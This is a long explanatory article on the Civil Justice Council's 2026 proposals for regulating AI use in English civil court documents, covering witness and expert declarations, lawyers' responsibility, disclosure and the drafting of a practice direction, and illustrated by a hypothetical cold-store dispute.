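The February consultation proposed requiring experts to explain every use of AI that was not administrative. Owen Hale, Mill Lane's expert, would have had to disclose and name an AI search tool if he had used one to find references to the compressor in 3,000 pages of maintenance records. Yet in the paragraph before this proposal, the Civil Justice Council had found it difficult to see why experts should always have to disclose such a use. The October final report removes some of this tension by requiring a declaration only where AI generated or influenced the substantive content of the expert's report. This appears to narrow the duty, but Hale would still need to consider whether the search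 influenced his opinion by determining which pages he read.

The CJC said it kept a declaration for experts for the sake of transparency. Carolino added that the CJC wanted a level playing field, a concern the group had raised in February. If one side's expert discloses AI use and the other's does not, only the first is likely to face questions about it.

The group decided against a general duty on lawyers to identify their AI tools. It had seen arguments that naming a tool could make AI use more transparent and show that someone had used a recognised and trusted model, but also that it might suggest responsibility for the content had moved from the lawyer to the tool. The group wanted to avoid that suggestion, which may be why it decided against the duty. An expert may still have to name a tool in practice. For example, Calder's lawyers could hardly test Hale's analysis of the temperature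 logs without knowing what had produced it.

### Permission and translation

In February the group thought a rule for parties who wanted the court's permission to use AI might help, although it accepted that they could already apply without one. By October it had decided not to recommend requiring parties to ask for permission. The rule considered in February would have allowed applications without making them compulsory, so parties would have had no duty to apply under either version. Nothing in the three accounts suggests that they would lose their existing ability to apply.

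The proposal on translation is harder to trace. A party that files a witness statement in a foreign language must also file a translation, which the translator certifies as accurate. The group asked whether parties should be able to use a publicly available machine translation instead, if they named the tool and the other side could run its own check. It considered limiting this to lawyers but thought that would be "unduly restrictive". If the final report makes no provision for machine translation, parties will still need a translator's certificate. The rule committee might then need to say whether a witness whose words were translated by AI can declare that AI did not influence the statement.

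### Disclosure, definitions and guidance

Lawyers were already using AI to search for relevant documents during disclosure. The courts have accepted technology-assisted review, in which software helps to sort large collections of documents, since *Pyrrho Investments v MWB* in 2016. In February the Civil Justice Council knew of no dispute over newer AI tools in which a court had needed to intervene, and saw no pressing need for parties to mention these tools in their disclosure lists. But it expected arguments about whether a party should have to reveal its prompts and how it had tested them. The guidance it recommended in October could address those questions before they cause disputes, if the separate review of PD 57AD allows it.

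In February, the group suggested that the term "AI" might be clear enough to use in the rules, even though its technical meaning is debatable. Its later focus on results makes the definition less important. Some definition is still needed, however, because a witness who has to declare that no "AI tool" influenced a statement must be able to tell which tools count.

The February consultation proposed amending several existing rules and leaving guidance to the professional bodies. In its October final report, the group wanted regulators to keep the main responsibility for guiding lawyers, but it also recommended a single new practice direction with guidance on sanctions and particular tasks. More of the guidance on using AI properly would therefore come from the court rules.

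The clearest reported effect of the consultation concerned litigants in person. In February the group said that regulating their use of AI would be particularly difficult, and suggested only that the CJC "may wish to consider" another report. Legal Futures reported that respondents still asked for guidance, and that the group gave this as its reason for recommending urgent work on the subject, although it was outside the group's terms of reference.

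## What would the new practice direction say, and how would it take effect?

The practice direction has no wording yet because the CJC left the drafting to the rule committee, but the recommendations settle its main contents. It would restate lawyers' responsibility for checking AI-assisted work and describe the sanctions courts can already impose, from public criticism to referral to the police. It would not add new sanctions.

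The committee has the most freedom over the guidance for particular tasks. In the passage that Legal Futures quoted, the working group gave witness statements and disclosure as examples, so the committee could add others. Machine translation is an obvious candidate, because the February consultation asked several questions about it and none of the reported recommendations answers them.

### Why the approach depends on what AI did

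The working group recommended a functional, risk-based approach rather than a list of forbidden tools or a rule that everyone must state whether they used AI.

A list would quickly go out of date, and everyone would soon give the same answer to a yes-or-no question about AI use. In February the Civil Justice Council observed that AI was becoming so integrated into legal software that it might soon be hard to tell when and how a lawyer had used it. The group also feared that a declaration in a statement of case would raise more questions for the court and cause delay.

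The approach considers both function, meaning what the AI did, such as correcting a word or writing a paragraph, and risk, which depends largely on the document. If AI writes two paragraphs of Calder's skeleton argument about its liability clause, Mill Lane's barrister can read the clause and the cited cases and show the judge any mistake. The function is the same if AI writes two paragraphs of Priya Nair's recollection of a telephone call, but Calder has nothing to check them against.

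This approach is harder to follow than a ban on named tools. A solicitor can easily tell whether anyone opened ChatGPT, but may not know which changes in a draft came from a paralegal and which from the word processor. The practice direction will therefore work better in firms that keep their interview notes and early drafts.

### The difficulty of defining AI

The February paper described AI as technology said to perform tasks that need intelligence, such as learning, reasoning and solving problems. It focused mainly on generative AI, which produces text, images or video from a user's instructions. Its general description of AI is adequate for introducing the subject, but would cause arguments as a legal definition because people disagree about which tasks require intelligence.

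A definition of AI can also be too broad. In June 2023 Judge Michael Baylson, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, ordered lawyers and people without lawyers to disclose any use of AI in drafting pleadings. *Is disclosure and certification of the use of generative AI really necessary?* (2023), an article in the American journal Judicature, pointed out that the order was not limited to generative AI. Read literally, the order could have covered a spelling checker.

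The group tried to avoid this problem in February by excluding administrative uses such as spelling correction. That works when each program does one job, but many products now do several. A word processor may correct a typing error and also offer to rewrite the paragraph, and a meeting application may transcribe an interview and then automatically produce a summary.

The February paper classed grammar correction as administrative. But when the group discussed trial statements in the Business and Property Courts, it thought that using AI to improve a witness's grammar or phrasing appeared to go beyond what PD 57AC permits. If Nair's notes read "he said it should be fine, he thought", a grammar tool might change this to "he said it would be fine", which is tidier but makes the engineer sound certain.

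Legal research software, which had divided the group's members, finds real legislation and judgments, but some products also write the argument.

Under the October test, the declarations would depend on whether AI had affected the substance of a document, so the committee could define AI broadly without requiring declarations for spelling checkers. The committee would still have to explain what "substantive content" means, and examples would probably help more than a definition.

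### Five uses of one tool

Suppose Mill Lane's solicitors use one AI assistant, built into their word processor, for five tasks in the cold-store dispute. The table applies the reported test to each task, though the committee could set the boundaries differently.

| Use | What the assistant does | Main risk | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Corrects typing errors | It changes a name or technical term | Administrative |
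| Transcription | Turns a recording of Nair's interview into text | A missing or invented word alters her evidence | Administrative, if the text matches what she said |
| Chronology | Picks events from emails and puts them in date order | Wrong dates, or omissions that favour one side | The named lawyer is responsible |
| Summary | Condenses maintenance records into a few paragraphs | Invented details or misleading emphasis | Depends on the document it goes into |
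| Drafting evidence | Writes Nair's account from the solicitor's notes | The account is no longer in her words | She could not honestly make the declaration |

Transcription is similar in function to spelling correction, but it carries more risk. If Nair said that the engineer "didn't promise anything" and the transcript omits "didn't", it reverses her evidence. The Civil Justice Council found that no generally applicable rule mentions automatic transcription of a witness's words or requires the lawyer to check the result. The committee could fill that gap with one sentence telling lawyers to check the transcript against the recording.

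The dates in a chronology are facts, but somebody has to choose which events to include. The assistant might include Calder's delivery of the cold store and leave out an email in which Calder warned about blocked vents. The group treated chronologies as advocacy documents, so Mill Lane's lawyer would put their name to this one and be responsible for it. Calder's lawyers have the same emails and can point out the omission.

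The rules for the summary would depend on the document it appeared in. In a skeleton argument, it would need no declaration. The group suggested in February that AI summaries of background facts or the history of the case might be unobjectionable in a statement supporting a request for more time. If the same paragraphs appeared in Nair's trial statement as her own knowledge of the maintenance records, AI would have generated part of the substance of her evidence.

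### Searching for documents

Disclosure differs from the other tasks because the AI usually helps to decide which existing documents the other side will see, rather than writing something for the judge. If it misses an email, Mill Lane may never learn that the email exists.

The established method is technology-assisted review. Lawyers read a sample of the documents and mark each one as relevant or irrelevant. The software finds patterns in their decisions and uses them to score the remaining documents. The lawyers check some of the results, correct the mistakes and repeat the process until the scores are reliable enough. In *Pyrrho Investments v MWB* (2016), Master Matthews, a High Court judge who dealt with procedural matters, approved this method, which the parties had agreed to use, for a case with more than three million documents left after duplicates were removed.

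With a large language model, lawyers can instead write a prompt describing what they want, and the model assesses each document against it. The results depend heavily on the wording. If Calder's solicitors ask for "complaints about the compressor", the model may miss the calculation Calder's engineers used to choose the compressor's size, because it isn't a complaint. Mill Lane would want to see the prompt. Calder might reply that the prompt reveals its lawyers' thinking about the case, which legal privilege can protect. The February paper predicted this kind of argument, which could extend to earlier versions of the prompt and the sample documents used to test it.

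The newer method also requires much less human reading. People still need to test the system, but they can leave the final selection to it. Lawyers often check the results with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents the software rejected. Suppose the model selects 20,000 of Calder's 200,000 documents, of which 9,000 prove to be relevant, and rejects the other 180,000. Calder's lawyers read 1,500 of the rejected documents and find that 15, or 1%, are relevant. This suggests that the model missed about 1,800 relevant documents and found about 9,000 out of 10,800, or 83%. Because the sample is small, the number missed could easily be from 1,000 to 3,000.

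Whether 83% is good enough depends on the alternative, since tired lawyers miss documents too. The percentage also doesn't measure how important the missing documents are. One of them could be an email in which Calder's engineer admits the compressor was too small. *Pyrrho* concerned older technology, but as the Civil Justice Council noted, the main issues are still the scope and quality of the search.

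### Why the disclosure guidance has to wait

A separate working group is already rewriting PD 57AD, which requires legal representatives to use technology for disclosure but does not specify what kind (National Law Review, 2026). If the AI practice direction set its own requirements for prompts and testing now, the revised PD 57AD could contradict them within a year.

The Disclosure Review Working Group's *Review of Disclosure in the Business and Property Courts* (2026) summarised a survey that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. Its 215 respondents were mostly London litigators who had chosen to take part, so their answers may not represent the whole profession. Two thirds opposed making technology-assisted review or AI compulsory above a set volume of data. Some thought that large teams of human reviewers might sometimes be less accurate or more expensive. Others wanted to know which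 uses of AI were acceptable, how to validate the results and how much they had to explain to the other side.

The possible reforms include clarifying whether AI counts as technology-assisted review, addressing prompts and validation, and writing a best practice guide that could become part of PD 57AD. The Disclosure Review Working Group hoped to consult on its proposals in late 2026 or early 2027, so a final text is unlikely before the second half of 2027. The rule committee may therefore have to issue the AI practice direction without a section on disclosure and add one later.

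A revised PD 57AD would also leave a gap, because it applies only in the Business and Property Courts. Part 31 of the Civil Procedure Rules governs disclosure in most other civil cases. The AI practice direction could cover those cases, where parties often have less money for specialists in electronic documents.

### From recommendation to practice direction

Section 2 of the Civil Procedure Act 1997 established the rule committee, as Briggs (2026), a Supreme Court judge, recalled in a speech. The committee makes the rules themselves. It also drafts and approves the text of practice directions, but the legal power to make those belongs to the judiciary, with a minister's approval. A new practice direction normally goes through these steps:

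1. The committee puts the proposal on its agenda and may give the detailed work to a sub-committee. It already has a connection with the authors of this proposal: Lexis+, a legal information service, reported that John Cuss had joined its meetings as the CJC's link member. Cuss was also in the AI working group.
2. Committee members and drafting lawyers from the Ministry of Justice turn the recommendations into legal text.
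3. The committee decides whether to consult. In May 2026 the Civil Procedure Rule Committee (2026) arranged a six-week consultation on deciding small claims without a hearing, after testing the idea through a pilot practice direction.
4. The committee approves the text, often after several revisions.
5. The Master of the Rolls makes the practice direction, using a power that the Lord Chief Justice has delegated under the Constitutional Reform Act 2005. A justice minister approves it on the Lord Chancellor's behalf.
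6. The Ministry of Justice publishes it in an update to the rules, with a start date and any arrangements for cases already under way.

The fifth step is more formal for a rule change. A majority of the committee signs the new rule, and the Lord Chancellor may allow or disallow it. The government then puts it before Parliament as a statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation, which either House can annul. Parliament has no such vote on a practice direction, and a rule overrides a practice direction if they conflict.

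The expert's declaration could take either route. Carolino reported that the group recommended amending the Civil Procedure Rules, which would suggest a statutory instrument. But in February the group had proposed changing PD 35, the practice direction that contains the expert's statement of truth, and it used the term "procedural rules" to include practice directions. The committee could also combine the two. In December 2025, for example, the Civil Procedure Rule Committee (2025) approved a new rule, 31.12A, and a matching paragraph in PD 57AD.

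### Birss's role and the likely timetable

Sir Colin Birss, who led the working group, succeeded Sir Geoffrey Vos as Master of the Rolls on 1 November 2026, three days after the CJC published the final report. He now holds the office that makes civil practice directions. The Master of the Rolls also chairs the rule committee by statute, according to its minutes (Civil Procedure Rule Committee, 2025), though the deputy head of civil justice can run its meetings, as Lady Justice Cockerill did in February (Civil Procedure Rule Committee, 2026).

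Birss is unlikely to let the proposal lapse. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reported his view that AI had "potentially transformative implications for justice". But he needs the minister's approval to bring the practice direction into force, and the other members of the committee may want different wording.

The Master of the Rolls also chairs the Online Procedure Rule Committee, which makes rules for certain online proceedings in the civil and family courts and in tribunals. This could be useful because the new practice direction would not apply to tribunals, which account for most of the false citations in Matthew Lee's tracker.

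As of early December 2026, the rule committee does not appear to have published a draft, a consultation or a start date. Most rule changes take effect in April or October. The committee approved rule 31.12A on 5 December 2025 to start the following April. On that timetable, the text of the new practice direction would have to be almost ready now to start in April 2027. October 2027 looks more realistic, unless the committee uses a special update.

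The process could take longer. The CJC published its final report on enforcing court judgments in April 2025, and in June 2026 the Civil Procedure Rule Committee (2026) noted that a sub-committee was still finalising the amendments. Ministerial approval can also cause delay. In July 2025 the Civil Procedure Rule Committee (2025) aimed to start a pilot on public access to court documents that October, subject to approval, but the pilot began in January 2026.

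The committee also has a good reason to consult again. The CJC's consultation did not ask about a declaration that AI had not "influenced" a witness statement, and the meaning of "influenced" has since become one of the main concerns about the proposals. A six-week consultation would be a small burden compared with years of litigation over that meaning.

### Whether existing duties need restating

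Much of the practice direction would restate what the law already requires of lawyers. The Bar Council saw no need for new court rules on AI in statements of case or skeleton arguments, because barristers must already follow the Bar Standards Board's code. The CJC started from the view that guidance was a matter for professional bodies.

Guidance is also much easier to update. The judiciary replaced its AI guidance twice in 2025, whereas every amendment to a practice direction needs a minister's approval. The National Law Review cited the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel's warning that detailed regulations could preserve "the prejudices or errors of today". A practice direction full of examples from 2026 software would have that weakness.

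PD 57AD is a more recent warning. It was meant to reduce the cost of disclosure and make parties cooperate. In the survey by the Disclosure Review Working Group, 67% of respondents thought disclosure now took up a larger share of the cost of a case, and only 19% considered the reforms a success. Nearly half reported more contested applications than under the older rules, while 9% reported fewer. These are impressions, and the volume of data has grown over the same period. But they suggest that an elaborate practice direction can give parties more to argue about.

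On the other side, the law firm HFW's briefing, *The use of AI in preparing court documents*, described how quickly AI had become part of everyday legal work. HFW argued that if English civil litigation is to embrace AI, it needs a clear statement of core principles, above all that people remain responsible for what AI helps them write. The Law Society also wanted clear rules for solicitors, the Law Gazette reported, but thought the Solicitors Regulation Authority should review its code of conduct as well. New York's court system has already adopted a similar solution, a uniform minimum standard that largely reflects the existing duties of judges and lawyers, according to the New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts*.

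Restating a duty in a practice direction would also change its effect. Under rule 3.4 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a judge can strike out a statement of case because a party has failed to comply with a practice direction, but not because it has failed to follow a regulator's guidance. Judges would rarely strike one out over a careless citation, but the other side could point to a specific breach when asking for its costs. The Bar Council might therefore reasonably ask the committee to keep the restatement close to the existing duties, since a small difference in wording could accidentally create a new obligation.

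The case for a practice direction is modest for lawyers' own documents but much stronger for evidence, because the proposed declarations need a binding text. The committee has to write that text for witnesses and experts anyway, so adding a page on lawyers' duties would take little extra work. HFW favoured a flexible approach based on principles, which would suit this page well. The page could state who must check the document and what they must check, and leave advice about particular products to the regulators.

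## Why would lawyers not have to declare AI use in their written arguments?

The working group concluded that lawyers are already responsible for their written arguments, and that declaring AI use would add little. The lawyer named on a statement of case, skeleton argument or other advocacy document would therefore not have to say that AI helped write it, list the tools or ask the court's permission to use them.

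In the cold-store dispute, Calder's barrister could use an AI model to draft the section of the skeleton argument on Calder's liability clause, edit the result and file it without mentioning the model. The judge could still ask about AI use, and the barrister would have to answer truthfully. If one of the cited judgments did not exist, the barrister would face the penalties the High Court described in *Ayinde*, just as if a trainee had supplied the citation.

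In its July update, the group had already described the existing framework of professional responsibility as "sufficient" for these documents (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*).

### Responsibility without a declaration

A barrister or solicitor who files a document must be able to take responsibility for it, however they produced it. In February the Civil Justice Council was "not convinced" that lawyers needed to mention AI, as long as it was clear who took responsibility. It applied this reasoning to both statements of case and skeleton arguments, although a skeleton argument has no statement of truth and depends entirely on the advocate's professional duties.

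Researchers at Northumbria University argued in their response to the consultation, *Deploying Artificial Intelligence Responsibly* (2026), that submitting a skeleton argument is a legal act for which the rules of procedure and professional competence already make somebody responsible. In their view, who must answer for a bad paragraph matters more than whether it came from a trainee, a tight deadline or a large language model. They thought attempts to "micromanage" this responsibility were unnecessary.

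The Northumbria researchers also cited findings from PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, that practitioners feel personally responsible for AI-generated material. These findings suggest that practitioners understand the duty, but a solicitor who sincerely accepts responsibility for a document can still fail to look up the cases in it.

Most of the professional bodies, including the Bar Council, agreed with the group. In its April 2026 response, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers argued that no document should need an AI declaration if it clearly named the responsible lawyer. Read literally, this would also have exempted many trial witness statements. The association thought a declaration would conflict with the UK's policy of encouraging innovation in AI. The Law Society called for clear rules, which is compatible with having no declaration.

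In Birmingham Law Society's *Response to consultation on CJC The Use of AI* (2026), its Legal Tech Committee, which includes academics and practitioners, opposed a general declaration of AI use for statements of case and advocacy documents. It preferred to strengthen responsibility through professional culture, guidance and training.

Lawyers had an interest in this outcome because they would have had to make the declarations, so their agreement should carry limited weight. But the Birmingham committee supported a declaration for trial witness statements when the group was proposing that lawyers make it, so the committee evidently did not oppose every new burden on the profession.

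Requiring a lawyer's name could slightly change current practice. Under PD 5A, the practice direction on court documents, a solicitor who drafts a statement of case for a firm signs it in the firm's name. If the new practice direction requires an individual's name, a supervising partner will have a stronger personal reason to read the document before it goes out. The rule committee should settle whether a firm's name is enough.

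### Garfield Law and the limits of a name

Most lawyers use AI to help with drafting, but at Garfield Law it is central to the service. The Civil Justice Council said Garfield "could be called an AI law firm". The firm uses a legal AI platform to produce simple court documents, including particulars of claim, which set out a claimant's case. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates the firm, required it to name solicitors who remain accountable for meeting professional standards. A human lawyer oversees all the documents.

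Suppose Mill Lane uses a firm like Garfield to recover £4,000 from a café for unpaid deliveries. The platform drafts the claim from the invoices but misses an email showing that the café has already paid £1,500. Mill Lane's finance manager signs the statement of truth without noticing the mistake. Mill Lane is responsible for putting forward the wrong figure, and the finance manager could be in serious trouble if they did not honestly believe the figure was right. The designated solicitor must answer for the firm's failure to catch the mistake. The platform owes no duties to the court, so none of them can pass the blame to it.

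The café would learn almost nothing from an AI declaration, and less than it would from the firm's name, because the firm would put the same declaration on every claim.

It is harder to say how much the responsible lawyer must do. AI makes drafting so fast that one solicitor could put their name to 300 claims a week. Spending five minutes on each would take 25 hours. If the solicitor read only one claim in ten, most would reach the court without any lawyer having read them in full. The solicitor would be equally responsible in both cases, but mistakes would be much more likely to reach the court in the second. Neither the solicitor's name nor an AI declaration would show which method the firm used.

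The Solicitors Regulation Authority can ask the firm how it samples documents, what errors it finds and what it does about them. A judge deciding one £4,000 claim has neither the time nor the information to investigate this. The CJC therefore has good reason to rely on regulators when a firm produces documents on a large scale.

### Deciding which uses to declare

A duty to declare AI use would have to specify which uses it covers. The Civil Justice Council gave three examples that might or might not be covered: writing out evidence or factual assertions, administrative tasks such as transcription, and finding legal sources and generating legal argument from them.

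Mill Lane's particulars of claim could involve all three. Its solicitor dictates the first draft, uses an AI assistant to put the emails in date order and shorten two paragraphs, and finds a case on defective equipment with research software. The solicitor then rewrites most of the draft by hand. A declaration that "AI assisted in preparing this document" would be accurate, but Calder could not tell from it whether the model had invented an allegation or only corrected punctuation. A detailed account would be more useful, but the solicitor might not be able to give one, because lawyers' everyday software increasingly includes AI features.

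The Birmingham committee thought a general disclosure rule would be difficult to apply consistently and might cause "satellite disputes", arguments about procedure that do little to resolve the case. For example, Calder's solicitors might notice some awkward phrases in Mill Lane's claim and ask why it contains no declaration. Mill Lane's solicitor might reply that AI had only tidied the wording. Calder could then ask the court to order a fuller explanation, and the parties would be paying for a hearing about how the claim was drafted before anyone had examined the compressor. Mill Lane might also claim legal privilege over some of the answers.

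A clear rule, such as requiring a declaration whenever a document contains a complete sentence written by AI, could prevent some of these arguments. But it would cover a harmless sentence that the lawyer had checked carefully, and miss a legal theory that AI had suggested and the lawyer had put into their own words.

The difficulty of drawing a boundary cannot by itself justify exempting lawyers, because the group accepted a similar difficulty for witnesses and experts, who would have to decide whether AI had "influenced" the substance of their evidence. A stronger reason is that the other side can usually test a written argument against the law and the evidence, so a declaration would add less. That reason is weaker for factual allegations in a statement of case, such as what Calder's engineer said on the telephone, although Mill Lane would still have to prove them.

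### The disagreement over legal research software

The Civil Justice Council reported in February that the group's members disagreed about legal research software, but it did not explain the competing views or say who held them.

One reasonable argument against requiring a declaration is that lawyers have used searchable databases for decades without telling judges which ones. When an AI tool finds a genuine judgment, the lawyer still has to read it and decide whether it helps. There is also a reasonable argument for requiring a declaration, because false citations often begin in legal research. Some products also summarise the judgments they find, and someone who checks only the reference would not notice if the summary misstated a real case.

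If Calder's barrister uses such a product, it might find a real decision about a liability clause but report that the judge upheld the clause when the judge struck it down. The barrister would discover the error only by reading the judgment.

The group recommended no declaration for lawyers' written arguments, so it did not have to decide whether using research software should trigger one. The rule committee may still have to address research software in its guidance on checking. It could do so without settling the disagreement if it required lawyers to read the authorities they cite, whichever product they used to find them.

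### What a declaration might achieve

A declaration could prompt the judge to check a document more carefully. The Civil Justice Council made this point in February about litigants in person, while accepting that some might ignore the requirement. It said lawyers were different because judges can rely on their professional duties. Cases since *Ayinde* have shown that this reliance is sometimes misplaced.

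Declarations are less useful to judges when more lawyers use AI. Suppose a court receives 100 skeleton arguments, two of which contain false citations from AI. If only ten of the lawyers used AI and all of them declared it, the judge could concentrate on ten documents, each with a 20% chance of containing a false citation. If 90 used AI and declared it, the chance for each declared document would be about 2.2%, compared with 2% for the whole group, so the declarations would barely help the judge decide which documents to check. This favours the CJC's approach as AI becomes a normal part of legal work, even if a declaration would have been more useful in 2023.

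Barristers already have reason to check the cases they cite, because their names are on the document and a false citation can damage their careers. Supporters of a declaration could also argue that having to confirm in writing that AI drafted part of an argument might make a busy barrister stop and check. But dishonest or inattentive lawyers would be the most likely to get the declaration wrong, and honest ones might avoid useful tools for fear that a judge would take their arguments less seriously. That would work against the group's aim of encouraging responsible use.

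A declaration could also help opponents. In *Ayinde*, Haringey's solicitor had to discover without help that the cited cases did not exist, and might have started looking sooner if a declaration had identified the AI-generated paragraphs. But a competent opponent has to read every authority that could affect the result, including those in paragraphs a human wrote. A wasted costs order can also compensate the opponent, though only afterwards and perhaps not in full.

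A more promising alternative would be for the named lawyer to certify that they had checked the authorities, whether or not AI had found them. The Supreme Court of New South Wales requires something similar for written submissions prepared with AI. Requiring a certificate for every document would avoid having to define AI use, and the checks would also catch trainees' mistakes. It would focus the lawyer on checking the authorities, which is the step that keeps false citations from reaching the judge.

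If the CJC wanted to require more than a name, the Birmingham committee preferred guidance to a formal rule. Under that guidance, lawyers who use AI for research or drafting must independently verify all authorities, quotations, references and legal propositions before filing or relying on the document. This would provide much of the benefit of a certificate without adding another statement that lawyers might sign out of habit. But a judge would have no signed confirmation to rely on if the lawyer had not done the checks. The rule committee could reasonably start with a plain duty to verify and add a certificate if false citations continued.

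### Lists of tools and permission to use them

The group rejected a general duty to name AI tools partly for the same reasons. A lawyer may use several products on one document, and the court cannot tell from the name of a product with many functions what it did or whether anyone checked the result.

A list could also give false reassurance. If Calder's barrister named a well-regarded legal research product, Mill Lane's solicitor might trust the citations more than if the barrister had named a free chatbot. In February the group worried that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software.

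The Birmingham Law Society committee agreed that routinely naming AI tools would add little to statements of case and advocacy documents. It saw a better case for naming them in expert reports and some translations, because another party might need to know which tool produced a result to test it.

The committee's view on permission was closer to the group's February position than to a simple rejection. It supported giving courts an express power to permit or regulate AI for particular purposes, and preferred a general power to a list of approved situations. A general power would let judges respond to unusual or technically complex cases without waiting for the rule committee to amend the rules.

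A requirement to apply for permission would not have suited everyday drafting. Calder's barrister might finish the skeleton argument only a few days before the hearing, and an application to use an AI feature would mean work for both sides and the judge. Most judges would presumably grant it on condition that the barrister checked the result, which is already required.

The power that the Birmingham committee wanted would be much less burdensome, because parties would use it only when a particular problem arose. But judges may not need it, because Rule 3.1 of the Civil Procedure Rules already gives them wide powers to manage cases. These probably allow them to set conditions on how parties use AI where there is a good reason.

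### What regulators would have to do

The decision not to require a declaration makes the professional regulators more important, and Local Government Lawyer reported that the CJC wants them to take a consistent approach. They include the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Bar Standards Board and smaller regulators such as CILEx Regulation, which covers legal executives.

Joint guidance would be particularly useful because solicitors and barristers often work on the same document. Mill Lane's solicitor might send AI-assisted research to a barrister, who turns it into a skeleton argument and sends it back for filing. Each might assume the other has checked the cases. This is a realistic risk, given the law centre's habits in *Ayinde*. A single document from both regulators could set out who must check the cases at each stage and what record they should keep.

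The Legal Services Board could help coordinate this work. It has to approve most changes to the regulators' rules, so it could press them to cooperate and object if their requirements conflicted. The CJC set no deadline for the joint guidance it requested.

The training recommendation depends partly on compulsory ethics training that does not yet exist. For some years, solicitors and experienced barristers have largely chosen their own training, with no fixed number of hours. A regulator can recommend a course on AI, but it cannot assume that every lawyer will take one. Compulsory training would let regulators reach lawyers who see no need for it, who may be the most likely to trust a chatbot's citations.

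Lawyers already have a good deal of guidance on AI. The Bar Standards Board published an article on using ChatGPT in the courts in October 2023, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority published a report on the risks of AI in the legal market the following month. The Bar Council updated its guidance on generative AI in November 2025, with a warning about hallucinations.

In October 2026 the Law Society issued a practice note, a document that sets out what the society considers good practice. Solicitors do not have to follow practice notes, but doing so can make it easier to justify their conduct to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

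More guidance of this kind may not be enough, as Sharp warned in *Ayinde*. Regulators could also ask firms and barristers' chambers for evidence of their checks, such as who verified the citations in a sample of recent documents. They would not have to wait for the rule committee, because the duty to check already applies.

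## What would a witness of fact have to declare?

The CJC wants witness statements to include a new declaration that AI did not generate or influence their substance. Few witnesses of fact answer to a professional regulator for what they tell the court, so the court currently relies on their signatures, on cross-examination and on rules about how people prepare statements.

### From interview to signature

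In the cold-store dispute, Priya Nair gives evidence about a telephone call in March with Calder's engineer. Mill Lane's solicitor explains what a witness statement is for, interviews her for an hour, and takes notes or records the conversation. The solicitor then turns the notes into numbered paragraphs in the first person and sends her the draft. Nair corrects it, perhaps more than once, and signs it with a statement of truth.

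The Witness Statement Working Group (2019), which reviewed practice in the Business and Property Courts, reported that the two sides usually exchange statements after disclosure and before they serve expert evidence. Each statement then stands as the witness's evidence in chief, meaning the evidence they give for the side that calls them. A judge can require the witness to give this evidence orally instead, but the group found that judges rarely do. Nair would probably go almost straight to cross-examination, and the judge might never hear her describe the call in answer to an open question.

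The solicitor may therefore have written most of the sentences in Nair's statement. Paragraph 18.1 of the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 32* (PD 32) limits this by requiring the statement to be in the witness's own words "if practicable". Under paragraph 20.1, the statement is the equivalent of the oral evidence the witness would give. If Nair described the call in the witness box, the judge would hear which parts she was sure of and which she was guessing at, but a polished draft can hide the difference.

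PD 32 also requires the witness to separate what she knows herself from what other people told her, and to name her sources. She must describe how the statement was prepared, for example through a telephone interview or an interpreter. This might already require her to mention an AI tool that played a large part, although the rule does not list AI among its examples.

Lawyers can obscure a witness's evidence without AI. Littleton Chambers' *Are these really your own words?* (2021) quotes a judge who criticised an 87-page statement in *Re One Blackfriars* as "somewhat over-lawyered". About two thirds of it consisted of long excerpts from documents or the witness's comments on them, and an AI tool could produce a similar statement in minutes.

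According to the White Book, a standard commentary on the Civil Procedure Rules, the emphasis on the witness's own words generally appears to rule out using generative AI in drafting. The Civil Justice Council quoted this passage in February. But the White Book is not law, and it acknowledged that there was no specific guidance on the point. A solicitor could also argue that if a lawyer may write the first draft, the lawyer may use software to write it.

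### What PD 57AC adds

PD 57AC has much more detailed rules for trial statements in the Business and Property Courts. It applies to statements signed on or after 6 April 2021. According to its appendix, on the Ministry of Justice website, the courts regard memory as a "fluid and malleable state of perception" that outside influences can alter without the person noticing, rather than as a fixed record that simply fades.

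Lawyers interviewing a witness should avoid leading questions where practicable and should never use them on important disputed points. A leading question suggests the answer or puts information into the witness's mind. For example, a lawyer should ask "What did he say about the summer?" instead of "Did he promise you it would cope?" Lawyers should also keep a full, dated record of the interview. They should write as few drafts as practicable, because going over a draft repeatedly may corrupt the witness's recollection.

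The solicitor may take the main responsibility for drafting, but all the content must come from the interview record. If something is missing, the solicitor should ask an open question, not write a suggested answer for the witness to approve. An AI drafting tool can easily break this rule. If Nair never mentioned how the call ended, a model might add that the engineer "reassured me before we hung up" because that makes a natural ending. Nair might then approve the sentence because it sounds plausible.

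Besides the statement of truth, Nair has to sign a confirmation and her solicitor has to sign a certificate. Nair confirms that the statement contains "only my personal knowledge and recollection, in my own words", and that nobody encouraged her to include anything that was not her own account. She also confirms that she has said how well she remembers the important points and whether documents refreshed her memory. The solicitor certifies that they have explained the rules to her and believe the statement complies with them.

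Neither text mentions AI, but a witness whose account came from a chatbot could not honestly sign the existing confirmation. In the Business and Property Courts, the new declaration would therefore mostly make an existing duty explicit. It would add more in an ordinary County Court claim, where the witness signs only a statement of truth, which confirms that the facts are true. A witness can honestly sign that even if someone else chose all the words.

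### The recommended declaration

According to Legal Futures, the witness would declare that no AI tool used to prepare the statement had "generated or influenced its substantive content". Witnesses who had never used AI would apparently have to make the declaration too, because it states that AI was not used in this way.

Carolino described it slightly differently, as a declaration that witnesses "did not prepare" their statements with such a tool. That wording could allow Nair to say truthfully that she had not used AI even if her solicitor's software had rewritten every paragraph. The difference may come only from the reporting, but the rule committee should make sure that the final text covers everyone who worked on the statement.

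Carolino reported that the declaration would not ban any tool, because it depends on the result of using the tool. Mill Lane's solicitor could therefore keep using a general-purpose AI model to transcribe interviews, even though the same model could make Nair sound more certain.

None of the published accounts mentions an exception for witnesses who cannot easily give evidence without AI. Suppose a witness understands questions but is slow to find words after a stroke, so she communicates through software that predicts the rest of each sentence. The February paper treated accessibility software as an administrative use, but hers suggests some of the substance of her evidence. PD 32 could accommodate her because it requires her own words only "if practicable". PD 57AC allows a party to ask the court to vary the witness's confirmation, generally without a hearing. The rule committee could let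 the court vary the AI declaration in a similar way, so that she could explain how she used the software and still give evidence.

### When a lawyer signs the statement

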